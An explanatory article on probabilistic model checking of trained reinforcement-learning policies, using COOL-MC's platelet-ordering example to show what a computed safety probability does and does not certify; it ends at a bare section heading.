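# What a model-checked safety probability for a learned policy certifies

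## How a safety probability for a trained policy is computed

Probabilistic model checking calculates how likely an event is in a system that behaves partly at random. An analyst writes a mathematical model of the system and states the event in a formal language, and a program called a model checker computes the probability. Researchers have applied the method to policies trained by reinforcement learning, a kind of machine learning in which an agent tries actions, receives rewards or penalties, and adjusts. Such a policy is usually a neural network that takes a description of the current situation and outputs an action. Inspecting the network's weights does not show how often the policy will end in trouble, and its average reward combines rare disasters with all other outcomes.

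In *COOL-MC*, Gross (2026) applied the method to a network that orders platelets for a blood bank. Platelets keep for only about five days, so a bank that orders too many has to throw some away, but ordering too few puts patients at risk. Gross calculated a 2.9% chance that the stock runs out within 200 steps.

### The model, the policy and the question

The model of the environment is a Markov decision process, or MDP. It has a finite set of states, including a starting state, and a set of actions. For every state and every action available there, it gives the probability of each possible next state. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and the chosen action. The current state must therefore include any past event that still matters, such as last Tuesday's delivery. An MDP usually also has a reward function, which is used in training but not in the check.

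An MDP alone has no single failure probability, because the outcome depends on what someone chooses to do in it. A policy supplies the choices. It is memoryless if it looks only at the current state, and deterministic if it always picks the same action there, so a memoryless deterministic policy is just a function π from states to actions. Once π fixes the action everywhere, only chance is left, and the result is the induced Markov chain. Its probability of moving from state s to state s′ is

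P(s, s′) = Tr(s, π(s), s′),

where Tr(s, a, s′) is the MDP's probability of landing in s′ after action a in s. Everything the checker computes about a trained policy is a fact about this chain.

The event still needs a definition. The modeller attaches labels to states, for instance "empty" to every state in which the total stock is zero, and then writes the question in PCTL, short for probabilistic computation tree logic. The platelet question looks like this:

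P=? [ F≤200 empty ]

The bounded reachability query P=? [ F≤200 empty ] returns the probability that the chain visits at least one "empty" state within 200 steps. F stands for "eventually", and the 200-step limit is called the horizon. Replacing the question mark with a threshold, as in P≤0.05 [ F≤200 empty ], turns the query into a requirement that the chain either meets or fails.

### How COOL-MC builds the chain

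Gross, Jansen and colleagues (2022) introduced COOL-MC, the tool behind the platelet result, in an earlier paper also titled *COOL-MC*. The tool connects reinforcement learning to Storm, a general-purpose probabilistic model checker. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026) describes Storm as a decade old and easy to build into other software. COOL-MC takes an MDP written in the PRISM modelling language, a trained policy and a PCTL query, then proceeds as follows.

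1. Start at the MDP's initial state.
2. Feed the variables of that state to the network and take the action with the highest output.
3. Look up every state to which this action can lead with a probability above zero, and add each one to the chain together with its probability.
4. Do the same for each newly added state. Skip states that are already in the chain, and do not go beyond a state that settles the query. (Once the shelf is empty, that path counts as a stockout whatever follows.)
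5. When no new states turn up, attach the labels and pass the finished chain to Storm, which computes the probability.

The network can select an action that is unavailable in the current state, such as an order larger than the free shelf space. Gross (2026) explains in *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* that the tool then substitutes the first available action in alphabetical order. The ordering actions in the platelet model are named pr0 to pr30, so this rule would replace an oversized order with pr0, which orders nothing.

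The tool uses only one output from the network per state, so the number of layers and neurons hardly matters, but the number of states the policy can reach does. This is an advantage over methods that encode the network itself as a set of equations. The construction above also assumes that the policy always takes its top-ranked action. For a policy that samples its actions at random, Gross and Spieker (2024) had to build the chain differently in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies*.

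### A chain small enough to do by hand

In an invented example, a shop sells one product, and its stock is in one of three states: "good", "low" or "empty". In "good", the shopkeeper waits, and the next state is "good" with probability 0.9 and "low" with probability 0.1. In "low", the shopkeeper can order or wait. Ordering leads to "good" with probability 0.7, to "low" with probability 0.2 and to "empty" with probability 0.1, because the order can come too late. Waiting leads to "low" with probability 0.6 and to "empty" with probability 0.4.

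Suppose the policy orders whenever stock is low. The chain then has these transitions and no choices:

| From | to good | to low | to empty |
|---|---|---|---|
| good | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| low | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

Write x_k(s) for the probability of reaching "empty" within k steps from state s. In the "empty" state itself this is 1 for every k. With no steps left it is 0 in the other two. For everything else, one step of the chain reduces the problem to a shorter one:

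x_k(s) = Σ P(s, s′) · x_{k−1}(s′), summed over all next states s′.

With one step left, the unsafe state can be reached only from "low", so x₁(low) = 0.1 and x₁(good) = 0. With two steps left, x₂(good) = 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, and x₂(low) = 0.7 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.12. With three steps left, x₃(good) = 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.12 = 0.021.

A shop that starts with good stock has a 2.1% chance of an empty shelf within three steps. Listing the paths confirms this. The only paths that reach an empty shelf in time are good–low–empty (0.01), good–good–low–empty (0.009) and good–low–low–empty (0.002), and their probabilities add up to 0.021. Over a long horizon there are too many paths to list, but the recursion needs only one more pass over the states for each extra step, so a computer can run it for thousands of states and hundreds of steps.

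If the policy waits in "low" instead of ordering, the same calculation for the same shop gives a failure probability of 10% within three steps, compared with 2.1% for the policy that orders. The result also depends on the number of steps. Over 200 steps, the failure probability of the policy that orders rises to about 89% because the small risk keeps recurring, so a failure probability means very little without its horizon.

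### The platelet policy

Gross's model follows the same pattern with more variables. It goes back to a planning problem for a regional blood bank in the north-east of the Netherlands, which Haijema, van der Wal and van Dijk, in *Blood Platelet Production*, treated with a combination of dynamic programming and simulation. A state in Gross's version has eight variables:

- the day of the week;
- five stock counts, one for each number of days of shelf life left, from one to five;
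- the pending order, which arrives the next morning;
- a marker for which half of the day it is.

The last of these is needed because each day takes two transitions. In the first, the policy decides how much to order. In the second, the day's demand arrives and the bank serves it from the oldest stock first. Any stock left on its final day is then discarded, the rest ages by a day, and the pending order is added as fresh stock. A horizon of 200 steps is therefore 100 days.

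The model counts stock in units of four platelet pools, with room for 30 units in all. On weekdays the policy can order anything from nothing up to the free space, and at weekends it can order nothing. Demand is random. It follows a Poisson distribution, the standard choice for counting independent arrivals at a known average rate (here cut off at 20 units and rescaled), and the rate depends on the day:

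| | Mon | Tue | Wed | Thu | Fri | Sat | Sun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pools per day | 26 | 20 | 32 | 20 | 26 | 7 | 13 |
| Model units per day | 6.5 | 5.0 | 8.0 | 5.0 | 6.5 | 1.75 | 3.25 |

The following example shows what the tool adds to the chain for one day. Suppose that on Wednesday the shelf holds 2 units on their last day, 5 with four days left and 6 with five days left. The network orders 8, and this first transition involves no chance. Demand then takes a random value from 0 to 20. The probability that it is 4 is about 5.7%, in which case the 2 oldest units and 2 of the next oldest are sold, and Thursday begins with 3 units that have three days left, 6 that have four, and the 8 fresh ones. The state after the order has only 12 successors because some demands lead to the same Thursday state. Demands of 0, 1 and 2 do so because any of the 2 oldest units left unsold expire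 that night, and demands of 13 or more do so because they clear the old stock.

Gross trained the network on this model for 25,000 episodes of up to 200 steps each, with a penalty five times as high for a unit of unmet demand as for an expired one. The eight variables allow about 12.4 billion combinations of values, but the full MDP, with every ordering choice left open, has 1,684,220 states and about 20.4 million transitions. The trained policy reaches only 5,209 of those states, with 41,987 transitions between them, because regular ordering keeps the stock on the shelf within a narrow range.

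On that small chain, the probability of reaching an "empty" state within 200 steps is 0.029. The probability is 0.0105 for a "full" state, where all 30 places are taken, which Gross uses as a sign of looming waste. The chain for the second query is slightly smaller, at 5,115 states, because the tool stops exploring at different points for different events. Both probabilities depend on the horizon, as in the toy shop. Between 150 and 400 steps, the stockout probability grew on average by about 11% of its value for every 25 steps added.

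PCTL queries can also cover how a failure comes about. Gross asked for the probability that the stock stays at 5 units or more until the step when it hits zero, and got 0.015, about half of the 0.029 total. So roughly half of the modelled stockouts happen without a low-stock phase in which a human planner could have stepped in. Neither the average penalty nor the 2.9% alone would have shown this about the policy.

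### The world, the simulator and the checked model

In this literature, "environment" tends to cover three things: the real system, here a blood bank with donors, couriers and patients; the simulator in which the network was trained; and the checked model, the MDP from which the tool builds the chain. The 2.9% applies to the checked model.

COOL-MC can train a policy in a simulator that was written separately from the model it checks. The user must supply an MDP in PRISM and may also supply a training environment written for OpenAI Gym, a common programming interface for reinforcement learning. Gross and colleagues write that, when given both, the tool "assumes no formal relation between the two given environment models". The states must correspond closely enough for the network to take them as input, and the tool offers ways of translating one set of variables into the other, but it does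 not compare the probabilities. Gross and colleagues trained one policy for 100,000 episodes in the Gym version of Frozen Lake, a small game in which an agent crosses slippery ice and moves as intended only a third of the time, and then checked it on a PRISM description of the same game. If the PRISM file had contained a different slip rate, the check would still have run but would have returned a different number.

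The platelet study avoids this gap because the network trained on the same MDP that the tool later checked. The MDP still differs from the blood bank, however. Haijema and colleagues distinguish oncology and haematology patients, who need young platelets, from trauma and surgery patients, who can receive platelets of any age. Gross's model has one stream of demand and always issues the oldest units first.

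Checked models vary considerably in how closely they match the real system, even within one author's work. *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026) starts from an MDP that other researchers built from about 17,000 intensive-care records. Another 2026 *COOL-MC* paper by Gross, on maintaining three road bridges, reports a 3.5% probability of a safety violation over 20 years but warns that the transition probabilities behind it are artificial. Storm processes both kinds of model in the same way, so the number of decimal places in a result doesn't show how realistic the model is.

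### What exhaustive checking adds to test runs

The obvious alternative is to let the policy run in the model many times and count the failures. This also has a formal theory, under the name of statistical model checking, and Storm did not include it at its launch, according to Dehnert, Junges and colleagues (2017), in *A Storm is Coming*. Counting gives an estimate with a margin of error and a confidence level. A bound that Okamoto proved in 1959, which *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards (extended version)* (2024) sets out, fixes how many runs are enough. To be within ε of the true probability with an error chance of at most δ, take

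k ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

runs. For half a percentage point either way at 95% confidence, that comes to 73,778 runs of 100 simulated days each. A computer can manage that without trouble. For a figure such as 2.9%, then, sampling would do nearly as well, and the exactness of the checker (up to a small numerical error) is a convenience more than a necessity.

Very rare events are hard to estimate by testing. By checking the full platelet MDP, with all ordering choices open, Gross found that the best possible policy has a stockout probability of roughly 3.14 × 10⁻¹⁰, or about one stockout in three billion runs. A million test runs without a failure would establish, at 95% confidence, only that the probability is below about 4 in a million, which is more than ten thousand times the true value. The trained network compares poorly, since its 2.9% is some 90 million times the achievable minimum, but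 a policy that achieves this minimum is optimised only to avoid stockouts, not waste.

The chain also contains behaviour too rare to appear in any realistic number of test runs. Under the trained policy, the expected time until the first order of exactly 19 units is about 4 × 10⁸ steps, or more than half a million years of simulated ordering. Testers would probably conclude that the policy never orders 19 units. The checker includes the states in which it does, correctly weighted, in every probability it returns.

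This computation works only if the chain fits in memory. In a test by Gross and colleagues, an agent had to dodge two moving obstacles on a grid. On a 10 × 10 grid, the full MDP had about 1.08 million states and 118.6 million transitions, and Storm ran out of memory. Fixing the trained policy reduced the states only slightly, to about a million, but cut the transitions to 29.3 million, and the check succeeded. Building the chain took 3,106 seconds and checking it took 226. On a 12 × 12 grid, the chain had nearly 3 million states, and the check failed even with the policy fixed. Test runs still work on a model of that size because they hold only one state in memory at a time.

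## What the result asserts and what it assumes

In the platelet result, the probability that a bank starting in the model's initial state has zero total stock at some point in the next 200 half-day steps is 0.029. This assumes that daily demand follows the model's seven Poisson rates, is independent from one day to the next, and never exceeds 20 units. It also assumes that the bank always issues its oldest stock first, that every order arrives complete the next morning, and that staff place whichever order the trained network ranks highest.

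A blood bank manager would like to conclude that, under this policy, this bank has about a 2.9% chance of running out in the next 100 days. Drawing that conclusion from the conditional result requires six more premises.

### Six premises between the model and the blood bank

1. The checker computed the model's value correctly.
2. The policy in the check is the policy that places the orders.
3. The label "empty" picks out the event that worries the manager.
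4. The model contains the states that matter.
5. The model's transition probabilities are close enough to the real ones.
6. The bank starts where the model starts and keeps operating under the conditions in the model.

In engineering, verification means showing that a property holds in a model, and validation means testing whether the model matches the world. Proof can settle the premise about the computation. Comparing files can show that the network on the bank's server has the same weights as the network that was checked, but whether the server feeds it the same inputs depends on the installation. The other four premises are about the bank, so the evidence for them has to come from the bank. For the transition probabilities, a theorem can turn a known bound on their error into a bound on the error of the result, but somebody still has to establish the first bound by measurement.

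The premise about the label deserves more scrutiny than it usually gets. In the model that Gross checked, the pending order arrives in the same transition as the day's demand, so the next state's stock already includes whatever the bank ordered that day. A state can therefore be "empty" only after a day on which the bank ordered nothing, such as a Saturday or Sunday.

If a Wednesday starts with 13 units in stock and 8 on order, and patients need 20 units, the bank fails to supply 7 units, or 28 platelet pools. Thursday still opens with 8 fresh units, so the checker counts no stockout. Under the model's demand distribution, the chance that Wednesday's demand exceeds 13 units is about 3.4%, so a shortage on that one day would be more likely than a "stockout" in 100 days, which has a probability of 2.9%. The 2.9% doesn't measure how often the trained policy lets stock get that low on a busy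 day. The training penalty covers unmet demand, which discourages such days, but calculating their probability would require a label for unmet demand.

The probability also depends on the start state. In the three-state shop, the policy that orders when stock is low has a 2.1% chance of an empty shelf within three steps if the shop starts with good stock. The same recursion gives 13.1% if the shop starts with low stock.

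A false premise can also make the real risk lower than 2.9%. For example, staff who see stock running low might borrow platelets from a neighbouring bank, which the model does not allow. A false premise therefore leaves the 2.9% unsupported, but does not by itself show whether the real risk is higher or lower.

Formal verification has always needed a model of the environment. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2017) describes a verifier as a program that takes a model of the system, a model of the environment and a property. In the field's traditional successes, such as checking device drivers, engineers could use a crude environment model because it allowed every real sequence of events, along with many that never occur. A driver that behaves correctly under all of these sequences behaves correctly under the real ones. Seshia and colleagues doubt that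 this works for something like a car in rush-hour traffic, where it may be impossible even to list the relevant variables and where a very permissive model would produce a great many false alarms.

A probabilistic model that gives each transition a single probability has none of this safety margin. Adding a possible event means taking probability away from other events, so no version of the model is more permissive than the real bank. Interval MDPs, which give each transition a range of probabilities, recover some of the margin.

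*Formal Verification of End-to-End Learning in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Fulton, Hunt and colleagues, 2019) gives a similar list of three assumptions behind safety proofs for vehicles: the system knows the relevant facts about its surroundings, the designer has a complete model of what every agent might do, and the equations of motion are accurate. Its example is a proof that a car never passes a stop sign. The sign's position is a variable in the proof, but a real car must work it out from a camera image. The platelet policy has an easier version of this problem, which is getting a correct count of the stock by age.

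### Whether the checker computed the model's value

Computing the 2.9% introduces little error. The checker runs the recursion from the shop example 200 times over a chain with 41,987 transitions, which takes about 8.4 million multiplications. It stops there because the query covers only 200 steps. The computer rounds each result to about 16 digits. None of the numbers is negative, so rounding errors can't grow through cancellation, and after 200 passes they amount to at most roughly one part in a trillion.

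Problems arise when a query has no time horizon. Suppose that each hour a pump breaks with probability 3 in 10 million, staff retire it intact with probability 1 in 10 million, and otherwise nothing changes. One of the two events eventually happens, and a break is three times as likely, so the pump ends up broken with probability 0.75.

The usual algorithm for such a query is value iteration. The program sets every unknown probability to zero and repeats the same recursion until a pass changes no value by more than a threshold, typically 10⁻⁶. For the pump, the first pass raises the value from 0 to 0.0000003. That change is below the threshold, so the program stops and reports this value as the failure probability. If the threshold applies to the relative change instead, the program runs for about 840,000 passes and reports 0.21.

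The stopping rule measures how much the value changed in the last pass, but the user wants to know the remaining error. If each pass removes a fixed fraction c of the error, the error at the end is about 1/c times the last change. For the pump, c is 4 in 10 million, so the error is about 2.5 million times the last change.

The pump is an extreme case, but the effect occurs in real tools. In *Sound Value Iteration*, Quatmann and Katoen (2018) gave PRISM and Storm a small MDP in which the correct answer is 0.75. At a threshold of 10⁻⁶, both returned 0.7248. At 10⁻⁸ the answer was 0.7497, but nothing in the output would have shown a user how much closer it was. In *Optimistic Value Iteration*, Hartmanns and Kaminski (2019) write that the threshold has "no formal relation whatsoever" to the final error, though they add that value iteration happens to converge fast enough on most case studies.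 Because the values climb from zero, a program that stops early underestimates the probability of failure, which is awkward for safety work. According to *Learning Algorithms for Verification of Markov Decision Processes* (2024), popular model checkers had no sound stopping rule until about a decade earlier.

One of the platelet figures, the expected 4 × 10⁸ steps until the policy first orders 19 units, does come from a query without a horizon. Each pass of value iteration can add at most one step to an expected time, so with a relative threshold of 10⁻⁶ it would have stopped after about a million passes with an answer of about a million steps. The published figure is 400 times as large, so it can't have come from plain value iteration at that setting. Anyone relying on such a figure should find out which method produced it.

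Several methods repair the stopping rule. Interval iteration runs two sequences, one rising from 0 and one falling from 1. The true value lies between them, so the program can stop when they are close and report the midpoint. This takes about 33 million passes for the pump. Quatmann and Katoen counted roughly 300,000 for a small example of their own. If the policy is not yet fixed, the falling sequence can get stuck on groups of states in which a policy could circle forever, so the program must first merge each group into a single state. Quatmann and Katoen's method needs no starting bounds. It computes the probability of reaching the target within k steps, and uses the probability that the outcome is still undecided after k steps to bound the remaining probability.

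Optimistic value iteration, Hartmanns and Kaminski's method, runs ordinary value iteration first, then guesses an upper bound slightly above the result and tests the guess with another pass. If the pass raises no state's value, the guess is a true upper bound. In the pump example, a guess of 0.76 falls by 4 billionths, which proves that the probability is at most 0.76. A guess of 0.74 rises by the same amount, so it fails the test and the program keeps iterating.

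A program can also avoid approximation by calculating with fractions, which gives exactly 3/4 for the pump. The fractions can grow very long, which limits the size of model the method can handle. The method would suit the platelet model, since its demand rates are simple fractions and the irrational factor in the Poisson formula cancels when the probabilities are rescaled to add up to one.

Software for these algorithms has had faults. Kohlen, Schäffeler and colleagues (2025), in *A Formally Verified IEEE 754 Floating-Point Implementation of Interval Iteration for MDPs*, report that the published pseudocode for one sound algorithm has an omission that causes trouble on just 1 of the 78 models in a standard benchmark set. They also mention an implementation of interval iteration for expected rewards that never finishes on some inputs. Their own implementation has a machine-checked proof that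 covers everything from the mathematical definition to low-level code. The code always rounds the lower bound down and the upper bound up, so rounding can widen the interval but can't push the true value out of it. The proof doesn't guarantee that the rounded bounds meet, but they did on all 49 test instances, and the code ran about as fast as unverified code. The parser, the preprocessing and a small amount of code that connects the implementation to the existing model checker remain unproved.

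Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues (2025), in *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs*, leave the model checker as it is and check its answers. Storm outputs a certificate, which is roughly a proposed bound for every state. A small program with a machine-checked proof of correctness then tests the certificate in exact fractions, using the same one-pass rule that confirms a guess in optimistic value iteration. Lower bounds need some extra information about which states can reach the target. They obtained valid certificates for 396 of 447 benchmark instances. Interval iteration with ordinary rounding often produced invalid certificates, and they found bugs in their additions to Storm through these checks.

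These certificates apply to queries without a horizon, but adding a step counter to each state would bring the platelet query into that form. The chain would grow to about a million states, a size at which the verified checker usually finishes within 30 seconds. The construction of the chain would still be unproved, because Chatterjee and colleagues do not verify the translation of a model file into an MDP, and COOL-MC adds a step that queries the network for an action in every state. A bug in either step would produce an exact answer about the wrong chain. Simulating the policy with separately written code is a quick way to check for this. Tens of thousands of runs would show if the real figure for the model were 5% instead of 2.9%.

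### Doubt about the model as a risk of its own

The 2.9% measures one kind of uncertainty, the randomness of demand inside the model. A manager also faces uncertainty about whether the model is right, and no amount of further computation on the model reduces that. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg (2010), in *Probing the Improbable*, combine the two in one formula. They had very unlikely catastrophes in mind, such as the suggestion that a particle collider might destroy the Earth. Let X be the bad event and A the statement that the argument behind the risk estimate is sound. Then

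P(X) = P(X | A) · P(A) + P(X | not A) · P(not A).

A safety report usually contains only P(X | A), the probability of failure X if the argument A holds. Suppose this is one in a million, the chance that the model is wrong is 1%, and the chance of failure if it is wrong is 10%. The total chance of failure is 0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.01 × 0.1, or about 0.001. This is a thousand times the reported figure, and nearly all of it comes from the 1% chance that the model is wrong. Improving the policy until the reported figure is one in a billion would leave the total at about 0.001.

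The same doubt hardly affects a larger figure. With 1% doubt and a 10% failure chance if the model is wrong, the platelet policy's 2.9% becomes 2.97%. But the doubt changes the comparison with the best possible policy. Inside the model, that policy is some 90 million times safer than the trained network. Once the doubt is included, its risk is about 0.1%, and the network is about 30 times worse. The ranking of the two policies is still correct, but most of the apparent gap between them lies in a range of probabilities too small for the model to estimate reliably.

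A critic can object that these inputs are invented. A model being wrong is not a repeatable event like a coin toss, so it has no frequency to measure. In *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight used "risk" for measurable chances and "uncertainty" for unmeasurable ones, and doubt about a model seems to be uncertainty in his sense. "Not A" also covers every way of being wrong, from a slightly high demand rate to a contaminated batch, and no single failure probability obviously fits them all. Every model is also wrong in some detail. Real demand has no cut-off at exactly 20 units, so on a strict reading the probability of A is zero and the formula is useless.

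A can be read less strictly, to mean that the model's answer lies within a stated distance of the real one, say half a percentage point. A model with many small errors can satisfy that. The mixture formula gives a range even without an estimate of P(X | not A), because any probability lies between 0 and 1. With 1% doubt about A, the real figure would lie between about 2.9% and 3.9% for the platelet policy, and between one in a million and 1% for the one-in-a-million system.

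Ord and colleagues also look for evidence about P(A) itself, for instance in how often journals retract papers, which gives a rough lower bound on the share of careful arguments that turn out to be flawed. That rate is a crude guide to any one model. A more persuasive reply, and the decisive one for very small probabilities, is that the objection undermines the small reported number more than it undermines doubt about that number. Suppose a report claims that a real system has a one in a million chance of failure, and that the chance would be 10% if the model were wrong. The claim then requires the chance of a wrong model to be no more than about one in 100,000, and someone who holds that nobody can estimate that chance has no grounds for the claim. The objection does establish that the doubt is a judgement, and that a report should state it next to the computed figure instead of combining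 the two into one number.

### The dispute over proof and physical systems

Computer scientists argued about this in the 1980s, when the proofs concerned ordinary programs. Brian Cantwell Smith's *The Limits of Correctness* (1985) opens with an incident from October 1960, when the American early-warning radar at Thule in Greenland signalled a massive Soviet missile attack. The radar had detected the rising moon, which its designers had not considered. Smith argued that a proof of correctness connects a program to a specification, which people write with a model of the world in mind. Logic covers the connection between program and specification, but no comparable theory covers the connection between the model and the world, where the program has to deal with everything the modeller left out.

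James Fetzer, a philosopher of science, made a more general claim in *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988). He distinguished an algorithm, an abstract structure that people can reason about deductively, from a program running on a machine, a physical process whose behavior has to be established by observation. A proof about a running program therefore relies on assumptions about the hardware and everything else the program depends on, and the evidence for those assumptions could always be misleading.

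Ten researchers, among them David Gries and Nancy Leveson, wrote to the journal to condemn Fetzer's article and its publication. A common complaint was that Fetzer had refuted a claim that practitioners did not make. Avra Cohn, who had worked on proofs about the Viper microprocessor, wrote in 1989 that logical reasoning can apply to descriptions of a chip but not to the chip itself. The logician Jon Barwise, in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness* (1989), attributed much of the quarrel to people confusing a mathematical model with the thing it models.

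Another reply was that Fetzer's point holds for all applied mathematics. An engineer who calculates the load on a bridge also reasons about idealised beams, yet nobody considers the calculation worthless. If the bridge falls although the calculation was correct, the fault must lie in the assumptions about steel, soil or traffic, so investigators know where to look. Likewise, if the platelet policy had been checked correctly and the bank still ran out every month, investigators could rule out the arithmetic and examine the other premises.

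Fetzer was right on the logical point, and the later literature has largely accepted it. Fulton and colleagues build safety proofs themselves and start from the assumptions that can undermine them. They still reject relying on test data alone, because showing that a self-driving car is safe would take an unrealistic amount of driving, and any small change to the car would mean starting again. They propose continually comparing the model's predictions with what happens while the system runs. Proposals such as Guaranteed Safe AI, which would have developers prove safety properties of AI systems relative to an explicit world model, have revived the dispute for systems much less predictable than those Fetzer discussed.

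Smith's argument is harder to answer, because a list of premises contains only what somebody thought to write down. The design at Thule assumed that the moon does not produce radar echoes, but nobody had stated this. Seshia and colleagues recommend that designers work out which assumptions about the environment are enough to guarantee the property and have the system monitor them as it operates. A blood bank, for example, could compare each week's demand with the rates in the model. This can reveal a change in demand even if nobody foresaw the reason, but monitoring can only detect changes in quantities that somebody chose to record.

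## Whether the checked policy is the policy that runs

A policy is the whole rule that leads from the stock on the shelf to the order that goes out. Besides the network's weights, it includes the stock count somebody enters, the arithmetic on the server, how the software turns the network's outputs into one order, and what happens if that order does not fit on the shelf. Two installations with identical weights can differ in any of these, so comparing the weight files, though easy, does not show that they run the same policy.

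### Four meanings of nondeterminism

People in this field use "nondeterministic" for four different things, and each has a different effect on the computed probability.

| What varies | Example at the blood bank | Effect on the check |
|---|---|---|
| The policy draws its action at random | On identical Wednesdays it orders 8 units 99% of the time and nothing 1% of the time | The checker can weight each action by its probability |
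| The model leaves the action open | Staff may order any amount that fits | The checker returns a lowest and a highest probability |
| The environment is random | Demand is 4 units one day and 11 the next | The model supplies the probabilities |
| The software varies | Two servers return different orders for the same stock | None, unless the analyst adds it to the model |

In model checking, nondeterminism normally means an open choice with no probability attached. If the choice is left open in the full platelet MDP, the minimum stockout probability is 3.14 × 10⁻¹⁰, which the best possible policy achieves. The maximum is 1, because a bank that never orders has an empty shelf once its last platelets expire, within five days. This range shows what the environment permits but gives almost no information about a particular network.

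### Top choice or random draw

Many reinforcement learning algorithms train a policy that gives each action a probability and then samples one, which makes the agent try different actions during training. Some designers keep the sampling after training. *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bacci and Parker, 2022) mentions adversarial environments and incomplete information about the state as reasons to do so. Other designers keep the same weights but always take the most probable action.

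Suppose an agent makes one decision per step. In every state, its top-ranked action is safe, but the agent gives a 1% probability to an action that causes immediate failure. If the check assumes the agent always takes its top-ranked action, the resulting chain never leaves the safe states, so the failure probability is 0 at any horizon. If the deployed agent samples its actions, its probability of failing within 200 steps is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 0.87. For that to stay under 2.9%, the agent would have to give the fatal action a probability below about 1 in 6,800.

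Gross and Spieker handle sampling in two stages. They explore the MDP as COOL-MC does, but follow every action to which the policy gives a probability above zero. They then merge the actions in each state into a single set of transitions:

P(s, s′) = Σ π(a | s) · Tr(s, a, s′), summed over the actions a,

where π(a | s) is the probability that the policy picks a in s. In the three-state shop, a policy that orders in "low" 99% of the time and waits 1% of the time moves from "low" to "empty" with probability 0.99 × 0.1 + 0.01 × 0.4 = 0.103. The chance of an empty shelf within three steps rises only from 2.1% to about 2.2%, because one missed order is rarely fatal there. The same 1% can therefore be harmless or disastrous, depending on the action it goes to.

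Gross and Spieker checked policies for three small games in two ways, first assuming the policy always takes its top choice and then with its actions sampled. In a road-crossing game, the probability of reaching the other side was 0.7 under both checks, and in an obstacle-avoidance game, the probability of a collision within 100 steps was 0.84 under both. In a wall-climbing game with falling objects, the collision probability was 0.0 for the top choice and 1.0 for the sampled policy. Because that last query had no step limit, any recurring risk, however small, would give 1.0, so the result does not show that a player would collide soon. The 0.0 still cannot be used as the collision probability of the sampled policy.

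Sampling also removes much of the reduction in states that makes these checks feasible. The last layer of such a network is usually a softmax, which never gives an action a probability of exactly zero. In all three games, the sampled policy reached every state of the full MDP. For the obstacle game, that meant 15,625 states instead of 625, and the run took 1,325 seconds instead of 1.5.

The method needs finite sets of states and actions, and a policy whose action probabilities depend only on the current state. For continuous states, Bacci and Parker group the states and bound each action's probability within a group by an interval. The deployed software must also sample from the same probabilities that the checker used, so a setting that sharpens or flattens the distribution produces a different policy from the one checked.

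Gross trained the platelet network with proximal policy optimisation, which learns by sampling actions, and then checked it as a function with one order per state. A blood bank that left sampling switched on would run a policy whose stockout probability had not been computed and might be higher or lower than the checked one. Checking only the most probable action can overstate the risk. For example, a robot without memory that always pushes at a jammed door will push forever, whereas one that sometimes samples another action will get away.

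### What reaches the network

When COOL-MC builds the platelet chain, it passes the network the exact state. A real bank has a database, which may lag behind the shelf or contain a miscount. If O(o | s) is the probability that the recorded state is o when the true state is s, the chain becomes

P(s, s′) = Σ O(o | s) · Tr(s, π(o), s′), summed over the readings o.

This has the same form as the formula for sampling, because a deterministic policy with an unreliable sensor acts at random relative to the true state. If the shopkeeper records "low" as "good" one time in ten, and so fails to order, the three-step risk rises from 2.1% to 2.8%.

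Gross points out that COOL-MC can check a policy on perturbed stock counts, but did not run that check for the platelet policy. In a related experiment, Gross disconnected the network's inputs one at a time, which has the same effect as a data feed stuck at zero, and recomputed the stockout probability. It rose from 2.9% to about 33% without the count of the freshest units, and to about 29% without the count of units with four days left. Disconnecting the oldest stock counts or the day of the week slightly lowered it.

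Gross interprets the large increases as heavy reliance on fresh stock. But one would expect a policy that receives a count of zero fresh units to order more, and so to run out less often. Part of the increase may come from the tool's fallback rule, which places no order when the policy's order is too large for the shelf.

Errors are far more common when the state is estimated from camera images. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, analysed an experimental system that keeps an aircraft on the centre line of a taxiway. A 24-layer network called TaxiNet uses each image to estimate the aircraft's heading and its distance from the line, and a simple controller steers accordingly. The aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the line and 35 degrees of its direction. With perfect estimates, the model checker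 found no violation. Păsăreanu and colleagues then ran TaxiNet on 11,108 images and put its error rates into a model for PRISM, another probabilistic model checker. When the aircraft was more than 2.7 metres left of the line, 68% of TaxiNet's estimates put it in the middle.

*Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023) divides the same taxiway into five bands. TaxiNet picked the right band for 84% of images taken near the centre line. Of the 398 images from the outermost band on one side, it placed only 25% in the right band and 38% on the centre line. Its overall accuracy was 62%, but its estimates were worst in that outermost band, where a mistake was most dangerous.

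These rates also depend on the light. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) tabulates TaxiNet's estimates separately for bright and dark conditions. Among images whose true and estimated states both fall into four selected combinations of position and heading, the estimate was right for 91% in bright conditions and 39% in the dark. If an analyst checks the controller with error rates from daytime images, the result therefore applies only to the daytime policy. The PRISM model also draws each estimate independently, given the true position, but successive images of the same stretch of taxiway look alike, so an error in one probably recurs in the next.

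Analysts can be more cautious in two ways. *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (2025) replaces each error rate with a range, chosen from validation data so that the model covers the real component with high probability. When a sensor is merely coarse, Gross and colleagues group the values it can't distinguish and let the policy take any action it would choose for at least one value in the group. In their example of a taxi without an exact fuel gauge, this gives best-case and worst-case probabilities instead of a single figure.

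### Memory, filters and new weights

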